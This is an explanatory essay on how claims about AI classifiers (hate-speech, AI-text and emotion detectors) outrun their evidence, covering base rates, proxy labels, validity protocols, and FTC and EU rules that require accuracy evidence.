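The problems caused by rarity produce the most alarming figures but are often the easiest to fix. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the AI-written texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts, or about 0.01%. At those rates, 99% of its flags would be correct if one text in 100 were AI-written, and 91% if one in 1,000 were. These figures are uncertain because the false positive rate is based on a single error. The true rate could plausibly be 0.05%, in which case only 66% of the flags would be correct if one text in 1,000 were AI-written.

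Hate speech is harder to detect than AI-written text. Tonneau and colleagues found that 0.29% of tweets were hateful under Twitter's own policy. A classifier that caught half of the hateful tweets would need a false positive rate below about 0.15% for most of its flags to be correct. Modern AI-text detectors have rates well below that, but a good detector can now tell human prose from AI prose much more easily than a classifier can tell insults from hate speech.

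An unrepresentative test sample can inflate scores and also change which system ranks first. Earlier tests on academic hate speech datasets ranked Perspective below academic classifiers, but Tonneau and colleagues found that Perspective usually beat them on HateDay's random tweets. New data can fix this only temporarily, because slang changes and AI companies release new models. Gemini 4 Carbon flagged 0.5% of recent news articles that Pangram classified as human-written, about 50 times its rate on the older texts, although some of the flagged articles may have been AI-written.

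Doubtful labels distort test results most when the category is also rare. Suppose that 300 of 100,000 posts are hateful, and that raters recognise all 300 but also mislabel 0.2% of the rest, or about 200 posts. A perfect classifier would flag only 300 of the 500 posts labelled hateful, so its recall would appear to be 60%. Something similar may have happened in HateDay, where raters had disagreed disproportionately often about the hateful tweets that classifiers missed, though those tweets may also have been harder to classify. Testers can avoid mislabelling when they create the cases themselves, as with AI-written texts and assigned lies, but not when the labels depend on opinions about what counts as hateful.

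A better model can make a bad proxy more harmful. If it predicts convictions more accurately, it also reproduces any bias in policing more accurately, and more people may use it because of its higher score. Fixing this requires recording the target itself, such as patients' illnesses instead of their costs, but that is sometimes impossible.

More data can't settle what "toxic" or "positively contributing" should mean. Hartmann and colleagues point out that when a model takes its definition from written instructions, the choice of definition moves to whoever writes the instructions. That may be an improvement, because that person can see that they are making a choice.

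People reword a score as a verdict after the model has produced it, so the remedy has to come from the people who use the model. Raji and colleagues report that Idaho used a faulty formula to set limits on assistance for people with disabilities. The officials who heard appeals were supposed to catch its mistakes, but they said it was "beyond my authority and my expertise" to question the result. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) argues that human-like language about AI deflects scrutiny while raising confidence. The argument is philosophical rather than experimental, but it fits the way people read "detects" or "judges" when the software has computed a resemblance.

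Models that explain themselves could strengthen this habit. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a human had written a text because a date in it came before the spread of LLMs. When the researchers changed every year to 2026 in 190 dated documents, at most four of its verdicts on either question changed, so the date had rarely decided the answer, however persuasive it was as a reason.

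### Why research claims escape scrutiny

Kou and colleagues offer the most detailed explanation of why claims about social benefit persist in research. They use a definition of accountability in which someone must justify a claim to people who can question it, judge it and impose consequences. Reviewers hold researchers to account in this way for accuracy figures, but usually nobody does so when researchers promise safer borders in an introduction. Kou and colleagues call an area without such scrutiny a "dead zone of accountability", adapting a phrase that the anthropologist David Graeber used about bureaucracy.

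Kou and colleagues identify three beliefs that protect over-claiming. The first, held by many researchers, is that justifying social claims isn't their job. Kou and colleagues reply that outside pressure can improve science, as it did in the 1980s, when AIDS activists objected to drug trials with uniform groups of patients and researchers developed a second valid way of running trials. The second belief is that researchers can just delete the claims from their papers. But readers would still infer social impact, because funders and universities reward it. The third is that nobody can trace how a sentence in a paper leads to harm, which Kou and colleagues consider a reason to investigate the connection.

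They also blame what they call computational capture, in which computable goals displace social or practical ones. Most research in the field relies on benchmarks. A new method that raises a benchmark score is easy to compare and publish, but a study of whether a clinic's patients benefited is not. Benchmarks limit claims about accuracy, as DARPA intended, but they don't test claims about benefit.

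The account is plausible, but Kou and colleagues present no new data and leave the causal links between claims and harm to later work. Their support for computational capture includes accounts from computer network researchers whose work reviewers repeatedly rejected as irrelevant when it departed from the usual technical framing. These accounts are evidence that the pressure exists, but not of how common it is. Kou and colleagues also mention an applied AI conference that has, for over three decades, asked for measurable benefits from working systems. Its existence shows that researchers can meet a higher standard if a conference demands one.

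*Automating Ambiguity* (2022) examined 100 machine-learning papers and found that 71% mentioned no social need, 16% mentioned one without justifying the connection, 9% justified it somewhat, and 3% did so rigorously. Only three of the 28 papers that mentioned a need made a rigorous case, which supports the complaint that researchers rarely defend social claims. But most papers in the sample made no explicit claim of this kind. Kou and colleagues would answer that these papers make such claims implicitly. That may be true, but if papers that mention no social need also count as making a claim, it is hard to imagine evidence against the theory.

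Their explanation fits the first version of the Delphi paper and the developers of iBorderCtrl, who used results from 32 volunteers to make a claim about real borders. It does not fit Workado, which ignored limits that the researchers had reported. ICE and the Home Office claimed too much without relying on a research paper.

### Sellers, buyers and closed tests

In *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, Thais (2024) attributes exaggeration to the "novelty trap". Investors expect quick results, so researchers and companies gain by exaggerating how new their work is and playing down doubts about its safety and reliability. One of Thais's examples is the Chinese company Baidu, which cheated on the ImageNet benchmark and used the result in its marketing.

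Raji and colleagues describe a less blatant case. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union tested Amazon's face recognition service on photographs of members of Congress, using the default threshold. The service falsely matched 28 of them with police mugshots. Amazon replied that police should set the threshold at 95% or 99%. But the company had promoted the service with thresholds of 80% or 85% and buried its advice to use a higher one in manuals. At least one police customer said it had not known of this advice. A low threshold produces more matches, which can make a product look more useful in a demonstration.

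These examples prove that some companies profit from exaggeration, but not that most do. The risk of punishment seems to have been small in the United States. In 2024 Sharma knew of no case of the FTC acting against a company for false claims about what its AI could do. The FTC's case against Workado followed in 2025.

Buyers have their own reasons to believe a claim. Raji and colleagues suggest that governments adopt AI as a symbol of progress or to hide unpopular decisions. They cite Indiana, where the governor persisted with an automated welfare system, part of a $1.4 billion contract, even though refusals rose by 54%. New York's transport authority went ahead with face recognition after a pilot with a reported error rate of 100%. In both cases, buyers ignored bad results. Their motives are harder to document, and an official who has already spent the money may simply hope the next version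 will work.

Secrecy is the best-documented obstacle to checking claims. The iBorderCtrl reliability results stayed hidden after the lawsuit, and companies that monitor pupils don't publish their false alarm rates. A company can also keep its reputation because nobody has tested its product. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of five commercial moderation services, notes that researchers had paid little attention to any of them except Perspective and OpenAI's filter.

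But secrecy can't explain why people keep believing a claim after someone has tested it. Jigsaw itself published evidence of Perspective's bias, and researchers kept using the score. Hartmann and colleagues attribute this partly to the use of Perspective in benchmarks such as HELM, which meant that researchers needed it to compare their results with earlier ones. Each new study then gave the next researcher another reason to use it. Hartmann and colleagues describe their evidence for this cycle as qualitative, but it makes sense for each researcher to keep using a flawed common measure, even if that is bad for the field.

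### Critics who repeat the hype

Criti-hype can also help an over-claim persist, because critics repeat the claim when they warn about it. Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* credits the term to the technology scholar Lee Vinsel. It also relays the writer Cory Doctorow's joke that Mark Zuckerberg keeps selling investors a "mind-control ray", meaning software so persuasive that people buy whatever it advertises. Critics who warn that Meta controls people's minds are repeating that sales pitch.

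Sharma gives the example of US Senator Jeff Merkley, who worried that governments could use emotion recognition to pick out dissidents in public with great accuracy. A law based on that fear might ban the technology at protests but leave employers free to use it, even though the software can't reliably read a job applicant's feelings either. Sharma adds that such warnings support the sellers' claims and could speed up sales elsewhere. The effect on sales is conjecture, because Sharma does not show that any warning led to a purchase.

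The history of the EU's AI Act is better evidence that the choice of argument matters. According to Sharma, early drafts dealt with mass emotional manipulation, and campaigners shifted the debate to whether emotion recognition works at all. The final law gives limited reliability as one reason for its ban. Other political pressures shaped the law too, so the campaigners' argument may not have been decisive. The experts who opposed ICE's plan had used the same kind of argument.

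*Start Where the Pain Is*, from Critical Studies of Education & Technology, summarises a related complaint by Vinsel that academics who say they care about the harms of technology often study the latest hyped invention, which few people use yet, instead of something that is already hurting people. The summary doesn't include a count of such studies. Waiting for harm also has a drawback, since a government can cancel a plan more easily than a system it has already bought.

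Even recent charges of hype can become outdated. Thais suggested in 2024 that the faults of LLMs made them "perhaps of limited practical utility", a description that no longer holds. A warning that software could identify anonymous writers from their style alone might once have sounded like criti-hype. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Claude Fable 5.2 received one anonymous review of a scientific paper at a time, with no list of suspects and no internet access. It named the right reviewer for 55% of about 15,000 reviews. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had been public. The ability depends on how much of a person's writing the model has probably seen, and a related model, Opus 5.5, identified the author of none of 91 stories by unknown writers.

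## How claims can be matched to evidence

Suppose a company advertises a program that "detects hate speech with 95% accuracy". Even if the claim is true, the owner of an online forum might learn almost nothing from it about how well the program would work there.

### Rewriting a claim

In this invented case, the company tested its program on 2,000 posts, half of them labelled hateful, from academic datasets, and the program matched the labels on 1,900. The claim that it "detects hate speech" overstates the result, because the labels record what raters thought. It would be more accurate to say that the program "agreed with most raters on 95% of 2,000 posts, half of them labelled hateful".

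This still leaves out the definition of hate. The forum forbids attacks on people for characteristics such as race or religion but allows ordinary insults. If the raters of the academic datasets counted insults as hate, the program passed a test of a different rule. The company writes down the forum's rule and has three trained raters apply it to a random sample of 20,000 forum posts. For 100 of these posts, at least two raters say the post is hateful, so the base rate is 0.5%. One of the forum's moderators also judges the same posts, without seeing the program's answers.

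| | Program | Moderator |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts flagged (of 100) | 60 | 70 |
| Other posts flagged (of 19,900) | 199 | 40 |
| Precision | 23% | 64% |
| Accuracy | 98.8% | 99.7% |

The program's accuracy has gone up, from 95% to 98.8%, but a program that flagged nothing would reach 99.5%. The two kinds of error are much more informative. If the forum deleted every flagged post, it would lose more than three permitted posts for each hateful one. If a moderator read the 259 flagged posts first, she would find 60 hateful ones, whereas 259 posts chosen at random would contain about one. The claim can now name a use:

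> In a random sample of 20,000 English posts from this forum in June 2026, at least two of three trained raters judged that 0.5% attacked people for characteristics such as race or religion. Version 3.2 of the program flagged 60% of these posts and 1% of the others, so 23% of its flags were correct. A moderator flagged 70% of the attacking posts and 0.2% of the others. The program is suitable for choosing which posts moderators read first, but not for deleting posts.

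The sample contained only 100 hateful posts, so the program's true recall could be from about 50% to 69%, and the company should report that range. The claim will also go out of date as slang changes. The full claim is too long for an advertisement, but "finds about six in ten hateful posts, with three false alarms in every four flags" would fit.

### The Construct Validity Protocol

The rewritten claim relies on the raters' labels and doesn't show what the program responds to. *The Proxy Presumption* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure for finding that out, called the Construct Validity Protocol. It is mainly for researchers who measure concepts such as novelty with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent texts. Researchers often call the distance between two papers' embeddings "novelty", although the papers may be far apart only because they cover different topics.

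The protocol has three phases. In the first, researchers define the construct and list other things that could affect the score, such as topic, style and length. They also collect texts that are clear examples of the construct, clear non-examples and borderline cases. Experts check whether the scores for these texts are plausible and which cues seem to drive them.

In the second phase, researchers design the measure so that it depends less on the other influences. They can replace names with placeholders, for example, or have an LLM rewrite each text without the property but on the same topic, and then calculate

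measure = score of the original text − score of the rewritten text

For example, the LLM would turn a post that attacks immigrants into a neutral post about immigrants. The topic's own effect on the score should then largely cancel out, as long as the LLM changes nothing else.

The third phase produces a "validity card", a report on up to five checks:

- Small, defensible changes to the method barely change the scores.
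- The scores agree with an independent measure, such as experts' ratings.
- Topic, style and similar influences don't explain the scores, and the scores help to predict human labels even when those influences are taken into account.
- The scores separate the clear examples chosen in the first phase.
- The scores are related to later outcomes in the way that theory predicts.

Li and colleagues consider the third check the most important for ruling out that a score really measures topic or style. With the photographs of convicted Chinese men, it would have helped to test how well a white collar alone predicted the program's score. Agreement with raters can't replace this check, since a toxicity score may match raters' judgements only because African American English influences both.

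The check requires judgement, as the researchers' own example shows. They tried two of the five checks on a measure of gratitude in online comments. Eight versions of the measure gave similar scores, but topic, length and style together explained 78% of the variation. This does not necessarily mean the measure is bad, because the researchers derived "topic" from the words in the comments. People usually express gratitude with words like "thanks", so the topic variable probably contained some of the gratitude itself.

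### What 17 papers reported

Li and colleagues also examined 17 influential papers that proposed measures of social concepts, published between 2020 and 2025 at three leading language technology conferences. They recorded whether each paper provided rigorous, partial or no evidence.

| Kind of evidence | Rigorous | Partial | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| A definition of the construct | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| Plausible content | 6 | 11 | 0 |
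| Stable or repeatable results | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| Agreement with an independent measure | 1 | 12 | 4 |
| Proof that the score isn't topic, style or the like | 0 | 11 | 6 |
| Prediction of an outside outcome | 1 | 3 | 13 |
| Isolation of the construct from other influences | 0 | 14 | 3 |

Most of the papers could show that their measure was stable, but none fully showed that it measured the intended concept. Partial evidence was often a dataset balanced by topic or a comparison with a related proxy.

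Li and colleagues chose a small sample of papers for their influence, so the proportions may not hold for the whole field. They suggest that future work use independent double coding. Their standard for the last row is very high because it requires methods for establishing causes. Under a more lenient standard, 13 of the 17 papers would still have no evidence about outside outcomes.

### Ten requirements for a shared tool

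A validity card describes one measure at one time, but a tool that hundreds of researchers rely on also has to be maintained. Hartmann and colleagues derived their ten requirements for such tools from what went wrong with Perspective. The first five are technical and the others concern governance.

| Requirement | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| Reproducibility | A fixed version that researchers can cite |
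| Validity | A statement of what the tool measures and where it stops applying |
| Context | Input about the speaker, the target and the conversation, or a notice that it is missing |
| Uncertainty | A score that reflects how far people agree |
| Languages | Separate test results for every language |
| Independence | Open source, with no ties to a vendor or to the systems it evaluates |
| Transparency | A model, training data and labelling rules that outsiders can audit |
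| Legitimacy | A definition developed with affected communities, with their disagreements kept |
| Accountability | Continuous independent audits and a published response to each finding |
| Sustainability | Several funders, so that none can end the service by leaving |

Only the requirement about context is specific to abusive language. Hartmann and colleagues say that seven of the ten requirements apply to any measuring tool, and that the two on uncertainty and legitimacy also assume people disagree about the construct.

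Some of these requirements have drawbacks. Using context requires collecting personal data about speakers and their targets, who may already be vulnerable, and auditing the raters requires publishing details about them. An open model would also let people who post abuse practise evading it. Funding is another obstacle, because research grants usually end long before a tool stops needing maintenance. Hartmann and colleagues don't estimate the cost.

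Parts of the plan already exist elsewhere. In 2022 Meta transferred Dynabench, a platform for testing AI models, to the non-profit MLCommons instead of closing it. A widely used open program for evaluating language models gives each test a version number, which changes whenever an update would affect the results.

### Do reporting standards change practice?

Nobody has shown that either proposal would reduce over-claiming. Hartmann and colleagues did not test a tool against their requirements. Li and colleagues have not run their whole protocol on a new dataset, so the protocol's benefits and drawbacks are unknown.

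Medicine has more experience with reporting standards. A 2012 Cochrane review found that journals that endorsed CONSORT, a checklist for reporting clinical trials, tended to publish more complete reports. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence that endorsement helps, because those journals may have been stricter anyway. A complete report can also describe a bad measurement. The 17 papers documented reliability best, largely because reporting how far raters agree has become routine. Researchers can evidently adopt a reporting habit, but this one has not led them to provide evidence that is harder to produce.

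### The American rule on advertising

US law already requires advertisers to have evidence for objective claims about their products. Under the FTC's *Notice of Penalty Offenses Concerning Substantiation of Product Claims*, it is unfair or deceptive to make such a claim without a reasonable basis, "consisting of competent and reliable evidence", at the time of the claim. Claims about health or safety need scientific evidence.

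The rule is much older than the current AI industry. In a policy statement, the FTC (1984) said that a company without such evidence breaks the law even if its claim later proves true, although the agency may then decide not to prosecute. The rule therefore covers over-claims in the sense used here, not just false statements.

How much evidence a company needs depends on the type of claim, the product, the consequences if the claim is false, the benefits if it is true, the cost of testing, and what experts consider reasonable. A company that advertises "tests prove" must have at least the tests that the phrase implies. Companies also need evidence for what buyers would reasonably take an advertisement to mean. For example, a forum owner could reasonably take "detects hate speech with 95% accuracy" to mean accuracy on ordinary posts. If so, results from an academic benchmark in which half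 the posts are hateful would not be enough.

### Enforcement since 2024

In December 2024, the FTC announced a case against IntelliVision, which sold face recognition software. The company had claimed that its software had one of the highest accuracy rates on the market, had "zero gender or racial bias", and was trained on millions of faces. According to the FTC, the company lacked evidence for the first two claims, and the third was false. Bloomberg Government's *FTC Order Prohibits Facial Recognition Tech's Unbacked Claims* (2024) reports that the proposed order barred claims about lack of bias without "competent and reliable testing". No finite test can prove that bias is zero, so a careful company would state the largest difference between groups that its test could have missed.

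The Workado case followed in 2025 and concerned an AI-text detector trained on academic text but sold mainly to marketers. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) says the company's evidence must be sufficient in "quantity, quality, and timeliness". Timeliness matters because a detector can miss much of the text from new models until its developers retrain it.

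In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan told the FTC to review earlier cases and, where appropriate, seek to change or cancel orders that unduly burdened innovation. In December the agency cancelled its order against Rytr, whose writing tool could generate consumer reviews. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* calls this the first FTC action to implement the plan. The complaint had accused Rytr of giving users the means to deceive others, not of exaggerating what its software could do, so cancelling the order left the rule about evidence intact.

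DiResta (2026), in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*, describes a dual approach in which the agency is more lenient about what AI products can do but still pursues false statements about them. In one case, Cox Media Group and two other firms sold an "AI-powered" service called Active Listening, which supposedly chose advertisements by listening to conversations through people's devices. The FTC alleged that the service used no voice data and that the firms resold email lists from data brokers at a markup. The FTC (2026) made the orders final in August, and the firms must pay $930,000 in total. Critics who believed the advertising would have warned about surveillance that was not happening.

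Companies that promised income have faced larger penalties. A proposed settlement with FBA Machine, which guaranteed earnings from online shops run with AI software, includes a $15.7 million judgment, partly suspended because the defendants can't pay it all. The proposed order against Air AI includes an $18 million judgment. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told Congress in April that such cases encourage growth by targeting "bad actors who undermine innovation through deception" (DLA Piper, 2026).

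The rule is still in force, but of these cases only IntelliVision and Workado were about how accurately a classifier worked. The rule also covers only commercial claims, so it would not have stopped ICE from asking for software to predict people's contribution to society, or the Home Office from treating a voice match as proof of cheating.

### A disputed statement about accuracy

The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (1 July 2026) argues that consumers expect AI to aim for truthful and accurate answers, so a company that secretly steers its system towards other goals may be deceiving them. The statement says this applies even if the company does so to comply with a state law, such as Colorado's AI Act. A company could avoid the problem by disclosing its goals clearly rather than in fine print.

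Part of the proposal fits the older rule well. DiResta explains that a wrong answer alone doesn't break the law, but misstating the likelihood of wrong answers may. The dispute is mostly about steering. The FTC (2026) approved the proposal 2–0 and took comments until 31 July. It had not adopted a final version when DiResta wrote in mid-August.

Groups that often disagree with each other opposed the FTC's proposal. R Street Institute, a think tank that shares the FTC's worry about a patchwork of state laws, says in *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026) that the proposal risks "algorithmic speech policing". The digital rights group EFF says in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* (Noble and Tsukayama, 2026) that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth. NCLC, whose lawyers represent low-income consumers, objects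 in *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* that the FTC treats correcting bias as a loss of accuracy.

If a developer steers a toxicity classifier away from flagging "I am a gay man", the classifier may agree less with raters who dislike the sentence, but it would measure toxicity better by Jigsaw's own definition. A regulator assessing the accuracy of a toxicity or hate classifier would therefore first have to decide whose labels count as accurate. By contrast, accuracy has a fairly clear meaning for an AI-text detector, because who wrote the text is a matter of fact.

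### Declared accuracy in the EU

American companies can avoid the advertising rule by not mentioning accuracy, but the EU's AI Act will require some of them to declare it. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, and their instructions for use to state that level and how the provider measured it. The instructions must also describe foreseeable circumstances that could affect accuracy and, where appropriate, how the system performs for particular groups.

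High-risk systems include software that selects job applicants, monitors students for forbidden behaviour during tests, or works like a polygraph for border authorities. Emotion recognition is also high-risk where the Act doesn't ban it, but content moderation is not on the list.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on new dates. The duties are to apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and border control, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

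The Act sets no minimum figure and leaves the choice of measure largely to the provider, so two companies could declare figures that buyers can't compare. The public may not see the most sensitive figures. An EU database will contain the instructions for many high-risk systems, but not for those used in law enforcement, migration or border control. If a company sold a successor to iBorderCtrl, border authorities would receive its declared accuracy, but travellers could not look it up in the database.

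### Published error rates for moderation

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms above a certain size to publish reports that describe their automated content moderation and include indicators of its accuracy and possible rate of error. The largest platforms must report twice a year and break the indicators down by official EU language. Common templates have applied to data collected since July 2025, and the first reports to use them were due in early 2026.

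Hartmann and colleagues point out that this law, the AI Act and Britain's Online Safety Act all assume that someone can measure harmful content. A template can ensure that two platforms report a number in the same field, but the numbers are comparable only if both platforms use the same criteria to decide which removals were mistakes.

Meta has reported how many of its automated removals it later reversed. Suppose that a platform removes 1,000 posts automatically, 100 of them wrongly. If users appeal 20 of the wrongful removals and reviewers restore 16 of those posts, the platform can report an error rate of 1.6%. A second platform with the same software might have staff recheck a random sample of its removals and report 10%. The second platform measures its errors better, but its reported rate is about six times as high. The first could lower its reported rate further by making appeals harder.

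Meta's newer global precision figure combines removals under all its rules, so it can't be compared with a reversal rate or with another company's figure for hate speech alone. To get comparable rates, a regulator could have independent raters judge the same random sample of posts for every platform, and report results separately for each rule and language.

### When caution misleads

Stricter standards for positive claims could lead researchers to make negative claims too freely. Bowman argues that this also does harm, because society can't prepare for the effects of capable systems if researchers deny that the systems are capable.

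Bowman's examples include test sets made only of cases that a particular model got wrong. That model scores zero on such a test by design, and similar models will also do badly, so the score can't show how capable they are. Another example is a well-known argument that a system trained only on text can't learn meaning. Bowman accepts it if meaning is defined as the relation between language and the outside world. But by that definition, even a program that translated perfectly using a detailed internal model of the world would not have learned meaning. Other researchers have cited the argument as if it showed that language models must fail at practical tasks.

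Bowman proposes that anyone reporting a failure say what kind of model failed, whether it was much weaker than the best available, and whether the test was designed to trick it or a similar model. He asks this only for failures because, he argues, developers try to keep a model's successes in the next one, but not its failures.

"AI detectors don't work" could be rewritten in the same way as the claim about hate speech, for example as "seven detectors tested in 2023 wrongly flagged, on average, more than half of 91 essays by non-native speakers".

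### Errors of the people whom software replaces

Demanding evidence about software can also keep bad human decisions in place. Few agencies know how often their officers misjudge visa applicants, and moderators disagree about many posts. If a system makes fewer mistakes than the people it replaces, rejecting it for being imperfect leaves the public worse off. The rewritten claim therefore includes a comparison with a human moderator, judged on the same posts and by the same standard.

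Equal error rates don't make a person and a program interchangeable. Suppose that human reviewers and a program each wrongly uphold 10% of complaints against innocent people. If a second reviewer heard each appeal, and the two reviewers' mistakes were independent, 1% of innocent people would lose twice. If the same program decided the appeal from the same information, all 10% would lose again. Human reviewers' mistakes aren't fully independent, since colleagues share training and prejudices, but a second person might still reach a different answer.

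Bowman adds that being fairer than humans on some measures may not be enough, because people sometimes defer more to a machine than to a human in the same position, and because standards of fairness can conflict. A useful comparison would cover the whole process, including the appeal and the official who sees the score.

### What a test costs

In the invented forum test, three raters each labelled 20,000 posts. At 100 posts an hour, that takes 600 hours, and repeating it in all 24 official EU languages would take 14,400. Large companies can afford this more easily than new competitors or volunteers, so a strict rule could entrench dominant companies.

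The company can save money by labelling all 259 flagged posts and a random 5,000 of the rest, which takes about 158 hours. Its estimate of precision would be just as good, but its estimate of recall would be much less certain, because the random sample would contain only about ten of the 40 hateful posts that the program missed.

The FTC's rule already accounts for the cost of testing, and the Digital Services Act exempts most small companies from its reports. It also makes sense to require more evidence when a mistake does more damage. A forum that uses scores only to decide what its moderators read first can manage with a rough test. The Home Office had far less excuse for weak testing, and checking ETS's listeners against recordings of known people would surely have cost less than the 9,000-plus appeals that followed.

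### Uses that accuracy can't justify

Some critics object to asking for better evidence at all, because it implies that good evidence would make a system acceptable. For example, a government could count criticism of its foreign policy as support for terrorism, build a classifier to find the critics, and truthfully report high precision and recall.

The same argument applies to software that infers sexual orientation from photographs, and to some extent to the EU's ban on emotion recognition at work and in education. A pupil, for example, may have good reason to keep her feelings private even if a camera could detect them correctly.

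This is a strong objection to treating accuracy as sufficient, but accuracy still matters. Inaccuracy alone can rule out an otherwise acceptable use, and people wrongly accused by a system need its error rate to defend themselves. Opponents of a system should also say which objection they are making, because those who reject it only for not working will have no argument left when a better version works.

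Refusing a use on principle can also give up real benefits, and legislators have to decide who bears that loss. The EU's ban on emotion recognition has medical and safety exceptions, and providers who rely on these exceptions will still have to declare how accurate their systems are.
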